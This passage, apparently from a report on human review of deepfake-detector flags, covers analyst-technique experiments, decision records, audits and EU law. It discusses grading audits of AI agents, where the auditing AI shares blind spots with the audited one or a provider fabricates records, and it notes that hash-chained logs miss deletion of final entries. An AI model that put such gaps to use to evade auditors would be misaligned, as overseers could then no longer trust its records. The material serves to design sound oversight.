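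The trial had 25 people in each group, and a simple 95% interval for the difference in correct answers runs from about −24 to +29 percentage points, so ACH could have helped or harmed considerably. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 combined evidence for and against. The trial therefore tested ACH as people use it after a short course.

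The comparison group also had some structure. Its analysts had instructions to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, name the most useful evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives, which is close to the procedure at the start of this section. Four fifths of them also reorganised the information into a table or list without being asked. The result is therefore some evidence that a full ACH table adds little when analysts already have a few good questions to answer, but it is not evidence against structure in general.

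Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This seems hasty, because their task supplied all four hypotheses and so couldn't test whether ACH prompts people to think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. That may be its most useful effect for someone reviewing a blurry video.

Later analyses have been no more favourable to the technique. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave, so it is not a separate trial. The ACH group judged the usefulness of the evidence better, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent. (Probabilities are coherent if, for example, those for four exclusive possibilities add up to 100%.) Adjusting everyone's figures to be coherent and then averaging across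 analysts cut the error by 61%. A bank with two reviewers per video should expect a smaller gain from averaging, but averaging takes almost no work once both have written down a number.

Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was vague, with terms such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. Across several tests of coherence, people using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did no better than people using no technique. They also rated evenly balanced evidence as if it favoured one side. The experiment could not measure accuracy because the correct probabilities were unknown, but it does address the complaint that earlier tests used unrealistically precise evidence. Karvetski and Mandel also report that Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH in an intelligence scenario and found that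 it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

Maegherman, Ask and colleagues tested ACH with 191 law students in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*. Some students learned about ACH and the rest received general information about biases. They then chose which questions to ask about a suspect. Both groups preferred questions that could clear the suspect, and their ratings of guilt did not differ. The comparison group showed no confirmation bias for ACH to remove, so this null result is weak evidence about whether ACH helps reviewers who do favour one hypothesis.

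Together, these experiments give a bank no good reason to require full ACH for flagged videos, and the bank should leave out ACH's scoring rule even if it keeps the table. Some alternatives look more promising. Karvetski and Mandel describe a study in which intelligence analysts worked through eight problems, giving probabilities for two possibilities in each and then choosing between them. Only 53% always chose the possibility they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning with diagrams that split a population into counts, this rose to 83%. Consistent choices can still be wrong, but the diagrams resemble the counts used for the desk (90 manipulated videos and 495 genuine ones), and most people find counts easier than formulas. Dhami and colleagues also recommend asking people how they would have read a piece of evidence if it had pointed the other way.

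### Whether having to give reasons helps

Organisations often require written reasons in the hope that people who must explain a decision will think harder about it. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that this happens only under particular conditions. People think more self-critically when they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know and who is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves to a position tend to defend it.

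Both failures could easily occur at a bank. A reviewer who knows that the head of fraud hates losses can write a convincing justification for almost any refusal. In commit-first review, a reviewer who learns only after recording a verdict that they must defend it has a motive to stop looking for more evidence. The bank should therefore tell reviewers about this requirement before they open the video.

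Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for how someone reached a decision from accountability for its outcome. They found that the first is more likely to encourage careful thought. Outcomes are a poor basis for judging single decisions. At the desk, for example, asking for a live call at a probability of 15.4% is the right policy, even though about 85% of those calls will go to honest people. A manager who treated each of those as a mistake would teach reviewers to stop asking. In practice, reviewers may well be pushed towards too much caution instead, because missed frauds are easier to discover than wrongful refusals.

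Process accountability also has a weakness, because people can satisfy it by just filling in the form. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle considers three tests that intelligence agencies apply to analysis and concludes that none is perfect. The tests are whether the analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. A bank can combine the first two by examining how reviewers reached individual decisions and checking their probabilities against outcomes over hundreds of cases. About 39% of the videos that reviewers judged 39% likely to be manipulated should turn out to be manipulated.

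*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether holding people accountable reduces automation bias. Participants worked on simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They could make errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, or errors of commission, following the aid when better information contradicted it. Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others.

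This is encouraging for flag review, but accountability can help with only one of the two errors. An accountable reviewer might avoid refusing an honest applicant because of a false flag, which is an error of commission, but can't catch manipulated videos that never reach them. The simulated cockpit also had other instruments that could contradict the aid, so a reviewer with only a video and a score would probably benefit less from accountability.

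Results from a simulated cockpit in 2000 may not hold for people working with current AI. In the more recent experiment on meals by Buçinca and colleagues, slowing people down reduced over-reliance, but nobody had to justify an answer, so the experiment did not test accountability. A bank could test it by giving its own reviewers videos whose ground truth it knows. Before they start, the bank would tell a random half that a colleague will question them about how they reached some of their decisions.

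### Reasons invented afterwards

One objection to written reasons is that they reveal little, because people can make them up after deciding. The evidence already described gives this objection some support. The crowd workers who blamed the picture when only the sound had been altered had no motive to lie. In the ACH trial, 9 of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, so the table would have misled a supervisor trying to learn why they decided as they did.

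Requiring reviewers to record their assessment of each piece of evidence before seeing the next can limit the problem. If they assess the face, then the device data, then the applicant's history, the final verdict cannot shape the earlier entries. The UK regulator recommends making notes at the time because people reconstruct their memories, a related problem. A system that stores the time of each entry also makes later edits visible.

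How reviewers record their reasons also matters, because "looks suspicious" can justify any decision. A colleague can check a more specific note, such as "Blurred edge along the left jaw from 0:04 to 0:06; I would expect this in about half of manipulated videos and two fifths of poor recordings." The two estimates are close, which shows that the blurred edge is weak evidence of manipulation. Asking for the strongest evidence against the chosen conclusion also helps, because an empty box is easy to notice.

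None of this proves that the stated reason caused the decision. A reviewer may distrust an applicant's accent, then record a blurred jaw as the reason for refusal. A pattern across many cases is better evidence than any single entry. If a reviewer who regularly cites blurred edges refuses applicants just as often when the edges are sharp, the blur is not causing the refusals. The bank could also give different reviewers two versions of the same test video, one with the blur and one without, and see whether their decisions differ.

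## What a decision record must contain for an audit

A *system log* lists what happened to a case and when. A *rationale* is the reviewer's explanation of their decision. A decision record contains both and identifies the item and detector version they apply to. Software writes the log automatically, so it takes the least effort to keep, and people easily mistake it for a decision record.

### A complete log of an uncertain review

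Suppose the invented account-opening desk keeps this log for one flagged video:

- 09:14:02: video received from the bank's app
- 09:14:07: detector score 0.83, flag raised
- 09:20:11: reviewer 12 opens the case
- 09:31:40: reviewer 12 requests a live call and closes the case

An auditor can't tell from this log whether anyone reviewed the video, even though the log is complete and unaltered. Reviewer 12 may have spent eleven minutes examining the applicant's face, document and device data, or may have opened the case, left, and come back to choose the safest option. The log would contain the same four lines either way. Logging playback would help only a little, because a video can play with nobody watching.

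*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which deals with AI in safety-critical design work, warns that recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted output is correct. A reviewer's sign-off also doesn't show that the reviewer could have decided otherwise. If the software disabled the "open account" button for every score above 0.8, the log would look the same as if the reviewer had been free to open the account and chose not to.

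A decision record must include the reviewer's rationale, the file they examined and the time they wrote the rationale. Otherwise, an auditor who finds the note "blurred jaw, probably poor light" can't tell which file the reviewer was looking at or whether they wrote the note before or after the applicant complained.

### The fields, with one record filled in

The table gives the fields of a fuller record and completes them for the same invented case.

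| Field | What the auditor can find out | Entry for this video |
|---|---|---|
| File hash and source | Is this the file the reviewer judged, and where did it come from? | Hash beginning 7c1e; recorded in the bank's app; received 09:14 |
| Detector version, score and threshold | What raised the flag, and would it do so again? | Version 4.2; score 0.83; threshold 0.70; run on the original file |
| What the reviewer saw, and when | What could have influenced the decision? | Video from 09:20; passport from 09:24; device check timed out, no result; score and heat map from 09:27 |
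| First judgment | What did the reviewer think before seeing the detector's score? | 09:26: "Genuine, filmed in bad light" |
| Hypotheses and evidence | Which explanations did the reviewer consider, and what separated them? | Manipulated, degraded or misdescribed. Left jaw blurred from 0:04 to 0:06, which fits the first two about equally. No copy of the clip found online |
| Probability and confidence | How likely did manipulation seem, and how solid was the estimate? | 6.4%. Moderate confidence: error rates come from several hundred past cases, but the device result is missing |
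| Action, authority and dissent | What did the reviewer do, what else could they have done, and who disagreed? | Live call, under the bank's rule for flagged cases at 4.8% or above. Reviewer could also open or refuse the account. Colleague would have opened it: "The blur matches the light" |
| Later ground truth | Was the video manipulated, and how does the bank know? | Applicant passed the live call next day. No impersonation complaint after six months. Probably genuine, not confirmed |

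This record still can't prove that the reviewer paid attention, but the auditor can check it against the video. If the jaw isn't blurred between 0:04 and 0:06, the note is false or belongs to another video.

The reviewer's first judgment, made before seeing the score and the heat map, matters most when the reviewer rejects a video, because a rejection that merely repeats the flag adds no evidence. An auditor who sees only the final verdict can't tell whether the reviewer reached it independently. Even the first judgment isn't fully independent, since the reviewer knows the video was flagged.

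The device check entry shows why a record should distinguish a check that found nothing from one that never ran. In the invented figures used earlier, 99% of poor but genuine recordings and 60% of manipulated ones show no virtual camera. If the check had run and found an ordinary camera, the probability of manipulation would have fallen from 6.4% to about 4.0%, below the bank's limit for a live call. If the record wrongly said "no virtual camera found", an auditor would conclude that the reviewer had bothered an honest applicant without good reason.

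*From Scores to Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction for software that detects synthetic speech. Its decision record keeps several component scores beside the final one, so an analyst can see when two recordings have the same final score but one test was unavailable for one of them. On 4,080 recordings, the combined score had an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent) of 8.43%. WavLM, a detector that gives a single score, did better, at 6.71%.

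That gap arose because the record was built on a weaker detector than WavLM, not because it kept the components. The paper uses "auditable" narrowly, to mean that the components stay visible for later analysis. The researchers did not test whether a human auditor could do anything useful with them.

### Which findings a record can support

In the July 2026 technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen proposes a criterion of *evidentiary adequacy*, which concerns what an auditor can establish from a record. Janssen wrote the criterion for AI agents, which choose and carry out actions themselves, but the reasoning also applies to the desk.

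An auditor can use a record to settle a yes-or-no question only if cases with different true answers always leave different records. For example, a careful review and a coffee break could leave identical records, so the auditor couldn't tell from the record whether the reviewer had examined the case.

Janssen applies this to questions about whether an event of a particular legal category had a particular relation to another event. The record must then contain a *typing*, which assigns the events to their legal categories, and the *relation* between them.

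One version of the desk refuses every flagged applicant after 24 hours unless a supervisor steps in. Its log shows a flag at 10:00 on Saturday and a refusal at 10:00 on Sunday. If supervisors work only on weekdays, nobody could have intervened, but the log doesn't show whether one was on call that weekend. The auditor also needs a record of who had the authority to stop the refusal and whether that person was available during those 24 hours. Proof that nobody has altered the log would not supply this information.

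Janssen gives three more example questions: whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether information crossed an internal barrier, and whether delegated authority was valid when someone used it. A bank would face the last question if a temporary reviewer refused an applicant the day after the reviewer's permission expired.

A record must meet the criterion, but meeting it doesn't make the record good, because someone may have filled in the fields selectively or falsely. The criterion also covers only findings about particular events, and Janssen excludes properties of many decisions taken together, such as fairness. An auditor can therefore use it to ask whether a reviewer was able to intervene, but not how competent the reviewer was.

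Janssen has designed an experiment to test the proposal but has not run it. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions from different records. The first would see only the action log, the second would also see how events were related, and the third would see the legal categories as well. If the first panel did as well as the third panel on questions about how events were related, the criterion would be false or trivial.

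The experiment is needed because the argument so far is nearly true by definition. Janssen assumes a log with no information about authority and concludes that nobody can establish authority from it. In practice, an auditor can also ask for the staff rota or interview the supervisor, so the missing information may matter less than the argument suggests.

### Grading the auditor and the evidence

A record with all the right fields is of limited use if the fraud team can rewrite it or the auditor would prefer not to find problems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposed grading every audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

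| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited AI | Whose tampering the auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor reviews its own work | Same model family, tools and hosting | Nobody's; the evidence is the system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The AI system's, but not its operator's |
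| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Anyone's, once the system has committed the record |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component | Also the provider's, if it fabricates the record before committing it |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. For example, if a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the same AI model as the audited system and relies on that system's own reports, the audit gets 3, 0 and 0, so its overall grade is 0.

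Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scheme for AI agents and say that a classifier that scores an application for a human decision-maker needs only a conventional audit. The middle scale therefore matters to the desk only if the bank uses an AI model as an auditor. The other two scales, control and evidence, apply more widely. If a colleague of the fraud manager audits the desk from a database that the manager can edit, the audit scores 1 on both.

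A system can protect a record from later changes by including in each entry a hash of the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then breaks the link to the next one. Deleting the last entries breaks no link, however, because no remaining entry depends on them. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes software that filters what an AI assistant sees on a shared screen, uses such a chain and acknowledges that its check accepts a log with the last entries cut off. At a bank, someone could delete the final 40 decisions of the day and leave a valid chain. Sending the latest hash to an outside witness every hour, which is roughly what grade 2 requires, would expose the deletion.

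Grade 3 adds hardware or cryptographic proof of which software produced the record, but a signed rationale can still be false. If reviewer 12 invented the blurred jaw, these protections would only prove that nobody had altered the rationale after the system signed it.

The scheme has had very little testing. Ghanem and Al-Bander put numbers on it with a model whose parameters they chose themselves. It gives the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the audited system missed:

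chance = *d* × *c*, if the fault leaves evidence the auditor can examine, and 0 if it doesn't.

Here *d* is the chance that the auditor reports a fault once it has been caught, and *c* is the chance that the auditor's AI catches a fault the audited AI missed. The calculation uses a *d* of 0.6 for an internal team. For an auditing AI from the same model family, it assumes that 90% of the AI's misses have a cause it shares with the audited system, which gives a *c* of 9.9%. With these values, the audit reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%, and nobody has measured the true values. The calculation also leaves out false findings and faults that human auditors detect themselves.

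The model also gives a reason to distrust the overall grade. In the model, an audit graded 2, 2 and 2 has a higher overall grade than one graded 1, 3 and 3, but it finds at least 45.8% of faults of every kind, while the other finds at least 51.6%. A bank that used the scheme should therefore read the three grades separately. The only outside application so far is by Certisyn, which sells verification infrastructure and graded its own systems.

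Of 3,413 public web addresses Certisyn had recorded, 74 gave readings that stopped exactly at its instrument's size limit. A hash of such a reading is correct but covers only part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore make the useful proposal that each important record also state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer excluded and why. An audit of the desk's 585 flagged videos would have to state that it left out the other 9,415, which include all 10 of the detector's misses.

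### Four ways to test past decisions

An auditor can reconstruct a decision, have someone else judge it blind, insert items of known truth, and sample what the detector let through.

To reconstruct the decision about the flagged video, the auditor recomputes the file's hash, runs version 4.2 of the detector on it and repeats the arithmetic that gave 6.4%. The auditor then checks that the bank's rule required a live call at that probability. Reconstruction fails if the bank has kept only a compressed copy of the video or has deleted the old detector. If it succeeds, it shows that the decision followed from the recorded evidence, though that evidence could still be wrong.

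In a blind re-judgment, another reviewer judges the same material without seeing the original verdict, the score or the outcome. Disagreement is normal. Two reviewers who have the desk's usual error rates and make their mistakes independently will agree on 58% of the manipulated videos and 68% of the genuine ones, or about 66% of the desk's flags. Agreement of 66% is therefore not evidence that anyone was careless. Agreement of 95% would be a better result only if the reviewers were more skilled, since two people with the same bad habit also agree.

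Test items whose true status is known show whether reviewers are right. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI in software security, recommends slipping such items into the work to keep people vigilant. A few are enough to expose a *rubber stamp*, a reviewer who accepts whatever the detector produces. If the detector falsely flagged 20 genuine videos, a rubber stamp would reject all 20, while the desk's usual reviewer would reject about 4.

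Twenty manipulated videos are too few to measure a reviewer's skill. A reviewer who recognises 70% of manipulated videos would usually catch between 10 and 18 of the 20, which barely distinguishes them from one who recognises 80%. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 manipulated videos, and the estimate applies only to fakes like those used in the test.

The bank also has to repeat the test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an automated system wears down the skills that supervision requires, so a good result in January may not hold in June.

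None of this reveals the detector's misses, which never reach a reviewer. To find them, the auditor has to sample unflagged videos. The desk has 10 misses among 9,415, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about one on average:

1,000 × 10 / 9,415 = 1.06.

The sample has about a one in three chance of containing none of the 10 missed videos. An auditor who found none could say with 95% confidence only that the detector missed no more than 26 manipulated videos that month. With 26 misses, the detector would have caught 78% of the manipulated videos instead of 90%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10, the auditor would need to sample about 2,400 videos.

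The bank would need a stronger check than watching the sampled videos, such as contacting each applicant in the sample through an address it has validated independently. The usual reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of genuine videos, so would judge about 200 of the 1,000 to be manipulated when at most one or two are.

Checking the highest-scoring unflagged videos first would probably find more fraud for the same work. If 8 of the 10 misses were among the top 1,000 scores, an auditor who checked those 1,000 videos would find 8. The auditor would still need to check a random sample of the other 8,415 to estimate the total number of misses.

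### Why override rates mislead

The share of flags that reviewers override, a simpler measure that managers may prefer, can be the same for careful and careless reviewers. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 flags, of which 950 are correct, and two reviewers each override 50 flags, or 5%. The careful reviewer overrides the 50 false alarms and makes no errors. The careless one overrides 50 flags at random, so all but two or three of those overrides are mistakes. This leaves nearly 50 false alarms in place and adds nearly 50 misses.

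The same 5% override rate would be alarming at the invented desk, where 85% of flags are wrong and the usual reviewer overrides 72% of them. An override rate is meaningful only alongside an estimate of how many flags are wrong. That estimate must come from items with known answers or from cases where the bank later learns the truth.

A high correction rate is no more reassuring than a low one, since a reviewer who clears every flagged video without looking has a rate of 100%. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about oversight in general, and recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons given, the time spent and a close review of individual cases.

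*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document a reason whether they agree or disagree with the software, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements. Many organisations would ask for an explanation only when a reviewer disagrees. This makes agreement the easier choice and leaves the auditor with no reasoning to examine in cases where a reviewer may have agreed without checking.

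### What analysts and journalists ask for

The people who do this work mostly ask to see the evidence behind a verdict. For *Designing Deepfake Detection Systems*, Bezzaoui, Jarvers and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners in journalism, security, finance and related fields, who shared a concern about tools that don't show how they reach a result. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), which presents a research contest, likewise argues that analysts, fact-checkers and moderators need to know why an image is suspicious.

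The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes a study in which 24 US journalists role-played breaking news stories and chose how to verify videos. They could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for journalists, but they relied first on traditional methods, such as contacting established sources. They turned to the detector after running into barriers such as a lack of time.

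For a newsroom, then, the most important entry in the record may be a note of a phone call. A template built around the detector's output would have no good place for it. The study also suggests that people may consult the detector when they have the least time to question it, which is a reason to record both the score and when they saw it.

The University of Zurich's *Towards an All-in-One Media Forensics Tool* (2026) announces a talk by Matthew Wright, a cybersecurity professor, based on studies with 30 US intelligence analysts, 24 US journalists (probably the same people as in the role-play study) and 11 Bangladeshi journalists. It concludes that these specialists need a single tool for video, audio and images. Such a tool would make records easier to keep, because staff would not have to copy results from one program to another.

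A record can also help the next reviewer. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* describes a case in which ordinary editing overlays looked suspicious until human experts explained what they were. An entry such as "the detector responded to the caption graphic", rather than just "false alarm", might save the next reviewer from having to work this out again and give the developer something to fix.

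This is evidence of what practitioners want, but they may be wrong about what would make them more accurate, as the mixed results for explanations suggest. An auditor may also want different information from a journalist on deadline, such as the detector version and the name of whoever set the threshold.

### What records cost

Neither Janssen nor Ghanem and Al-Bander tested whether better records lead to fewer misses or false alarms, and *From Scores to Evidence* measured only the accuracy of software. Better records could plausibly reduce these errors, since an auditor who discovers a badly set threshold can have it changed, but this benefit is harder to establish than the drawbacks.

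The most obvious drawback of a detailed record is the time reviewers spend writing it. Counting staff time, requiring two people to clear a flagged video did only slightly less harm than refusing everyone flagged (about 640 units against 695). If writing the record doubled the cost of each review, the 640 would rise to about 740, and the bank would do better to refuse everyone flagged. Software should therefore fill in the hash, version, score and times, so that reviewers write only what they noticed and concluded. The bank could also require a full record only for refusals and a random sample of other cases.

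Long forms also encourage reviewers to fill them in mechanically. A reviewer with 40 cases left will soon settle on one sentence that fits them all. An auditor can look for identical notes and compare a few with the videos, but notes that are vague enough will pass both checks. Whether writing reasons improves the decision depends on who will read them and when the reviewer learns who that is.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with auditing. *PerceptFence* stores details of each decision but none of the screen text or speech. Doing the same at the desk would protect applicants, but nobody could judge a video again, and the hash would be useful only if a copy turned up elsewhere. Sampling unflagged videos means keeping the faces and passports of thousands of people whom nobody suspects. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge the conflict and suggest protecting only the records that an audit's conclusions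 depend on. A bank could also delete the videos after a fixed period and keep the written record longer, within legal limits, but it would have to finish any blind re-judging before the deletion date.

Finally, a record detailed enough for an audit can also help a fraudster. Someone who learns that a video scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.70 knows how far the score must fall, and someone who learns that the bank detected a virtual camera will try to hide it next time. The bank can give auditors the full record and applicants a shorter account, for example that it could not confirm the video was live and that they can verify their identity at a branch. Honest applicants will find it hard to contest evidence they have not seen, but a branch visit at least lets them prove who they are without having to dispute it.

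## What the law requires of reviewers and records

A police force, a visa office and a bank can use the same deepfake detector but owe different legal duties to the people it flags. Some duties require only that a human reviewer takes part in the decision. Others require that the reviewer is able to correct it, which is much harder for a regulator to check.

### Which detectors the AI Act covers

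The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as *high-risk*. The first draft, from 2021, listed police tools for detecting deepfakes as a separate high-risk use. The member states' governments dropped that entry in their negotiating position of December 2022, and the final Act of 2024 does not contain it.

Point 6(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting a crime. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of software that checks whether CCTV footage has been altered or whether pictures are deepfakes. Even with the separate entry deleted, a police detector is therefore still high-risk when its purpose is to test evidence,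 but not merely because it detects deepfakes.

The table applies the draft guidelines to seven uses of detection software. The rows marked "probably" are inferences, because the draft does not discuss those cases directly.

| Use of the detector | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police check whether a video in a criminal case is authentic | Yes | Evaluates evidence, point 6(c) |
| Police sort suspected child abuse images into new, known and deepfake | Not under 6(c) | Sets priorities without evaluating evidence |
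| Officials check a document for a morphed photograph when deciding on a visa | Yes | Helps to examine an application, point 7(c) |
| Border guards check a passport for the same thing | Not under 7(d) | That entry excludes travel-document checks |
| A court-appointed expert tests a disputed recording | Probably | Helps a court to establish facts, point 8(a) |
| An expert hired by one of the parties tests it | Probably not | Does not act on the court's behalf |
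| A bank checks an applicant's identity video | Probably not | No entry describes this use |

Software that sorts abuse images shows a weakness in classifying systems by purpose. If it mislabels a genuine image as a deepfake, police may start looking for a real child later than they should. The entry on evidence would not cover such a system, though the Commission notes that it could still be high-risk under another entry.

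The draft guidelines also leave unclear how early in a police case point 6(c) applies. They limit it to open investigations and prosecutions, which would exclude a tool that screens tips before a case exists. But they also mention verifying evidence before "in-depth investigations", so a check at the very start of a case might or might not be covered. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

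The invented bank is probably outside the high-risk rules. Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and its entry on biometrics excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The bank still has a general duty concerning its staff's understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed that duty from ensuring a sufficient level of understanding to taking measures to support its development.

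Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission explains that a system's purpose determines its class and that a person's involvement cannot change that purpose. A provider may use the person's role to help show that the software does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as filing exhibits by type. The provider would struggle to show this for a detector that assesses whether an exhibit is authentic, however carefully an investigator reads the result.

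### Logs, oversight and the two-person check

For high-risk systems, the Act divides legal duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For example, a software company might be the provider of a manipulation detector, and a police force might be its deployer.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for this work, since a victim of impersonation may complain after that and a criminal appeal can take years.

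Article 12 does not require the log to contain the reviewer's reasons. Janssen argues that a log can therefore satisfy the recording duty without showing whether anyone was able to intervene, which an auditor needs to know under Article 14.

Article 14 is the main provision on human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the people assigned to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

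- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

The entry on automation bias mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, although experiments have found both. A reviewer trained only to distrust the detector could meet this part of the article yet clear more manipulated videos because of that training. Reviewers can also be aware of a bias and still fail to avoid it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Reading a scan is a different task from judging a video, and the figure is a share of errors, so it does not show how often the clinicians made them.

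The Act requires a specific number of reviewers only for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying someone without their active involvement, for example by comparing a face in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate. The rule would not normally apply when an applicant submits a video to a bank.

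Requiring two confirmations protects people from wrongful matches but misses more true ones. Suppose each reviewer confirms 70% of true matches and 20% of false ones, and their errors are independent. Both reviewers would then confirm 49% of the true matches and 4% of the false ones. If the second reviewer copies the first, the figures stay at 70% and 20%. The log must identify the people who verified a match, and the Act's preamble suggests that automatically recording their separate verifications could be enough. However, two names in a log do not show that the reviewers decided independently.

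Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, such as police forces. A force must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in use. If the force has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Where a high-risk system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must generally tell them so, though special rules apply to law enforcement.

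No article expressly requires the provider or the deployer to measure how accurate the detector and the reviewer are together. The provider must state the detector's accuracy, and the deployer must find suitable staff. Both could do this while the detector and reviewer together made worse decisions than the detector alone.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

None of these duties applied to high-risk systems in December 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include police evidence tools. The European Parliament and Council moved it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

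The delay was partly because the standards are late. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Providers therefore still lack a harmonised standard for effective oversight.

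A provider can also keep selling a system without meeting the new requirements if it lawfully put at least one unit of the same type and model on the market before the relevant date and the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply eventually, and the 2024 Act set 2 August 2030 as their deadline.

This could create a bad incentive, especially for providers of detectors, which need regular retraining to recognise fakes from new generators. If retraining counts as a significant change of design, a provider could avoid the new duties by leaving an old detector as it is. If it doesn't, a detector's behaviour could change almost completely without the detector losing its exemption. The explanation of the rule in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not settle whether retraining counts.

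### Reasons and complaints on platforms

The Digital Services Act already applies to platforms, whatever detector they use. When a platform removes a video or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its rules, Article 17 requires it to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must describe the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether the platform used automated means to detect the content or to decide what to do with it.

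A user who learns that software flagged a video and a person removed it still does not know whether that person watched it. The statement the user receives also does not have to include the detector's score or error rate, so it contains much less information than an auditor would need.

Article 17 does not apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, which the Act's preamble links to bots and fake accounts. Platforms therefore don't have to explain their decisions to thousands of fraudsters. But a platform that mistakes an honest business for part of a scam network will probably also think the exception applies, so the business would receive no reasons when it needs them.

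Under Article 20, users of all but the smallest platforms have at least six months to complain free of charge. People who reported a video can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The first decision can therefore be fully automatic, with a person involved only if someone complains.

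This arrangement reserves reviewers' time for disputed cases, in which the user may also have supplied new evidence, but it does not help people who do not complain. The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but it does not require the same for the staff who decide complaints.

### Scores that decide in practice

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a bank account would probably count as a significant effect. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can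 demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the decision chain, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone with a real capacity to intervene. The two versions of the invented desk show how a process can meet one requirement but not the other. In one, the system refuses flagged applicants after 24 hours unless a supervisor steps in. A refusal that nobody looked at seems to be solely automated, yet an alert supervisor with enough time and authority could provide the kind of oversight Article 14 describes. In the other, a reviewer who approves every refusal without looking is in the chain but exercises no oversight.

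European data protection authorities advise that a human reviewer under Article 22 must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A bank therefore cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve decisions as a formality.

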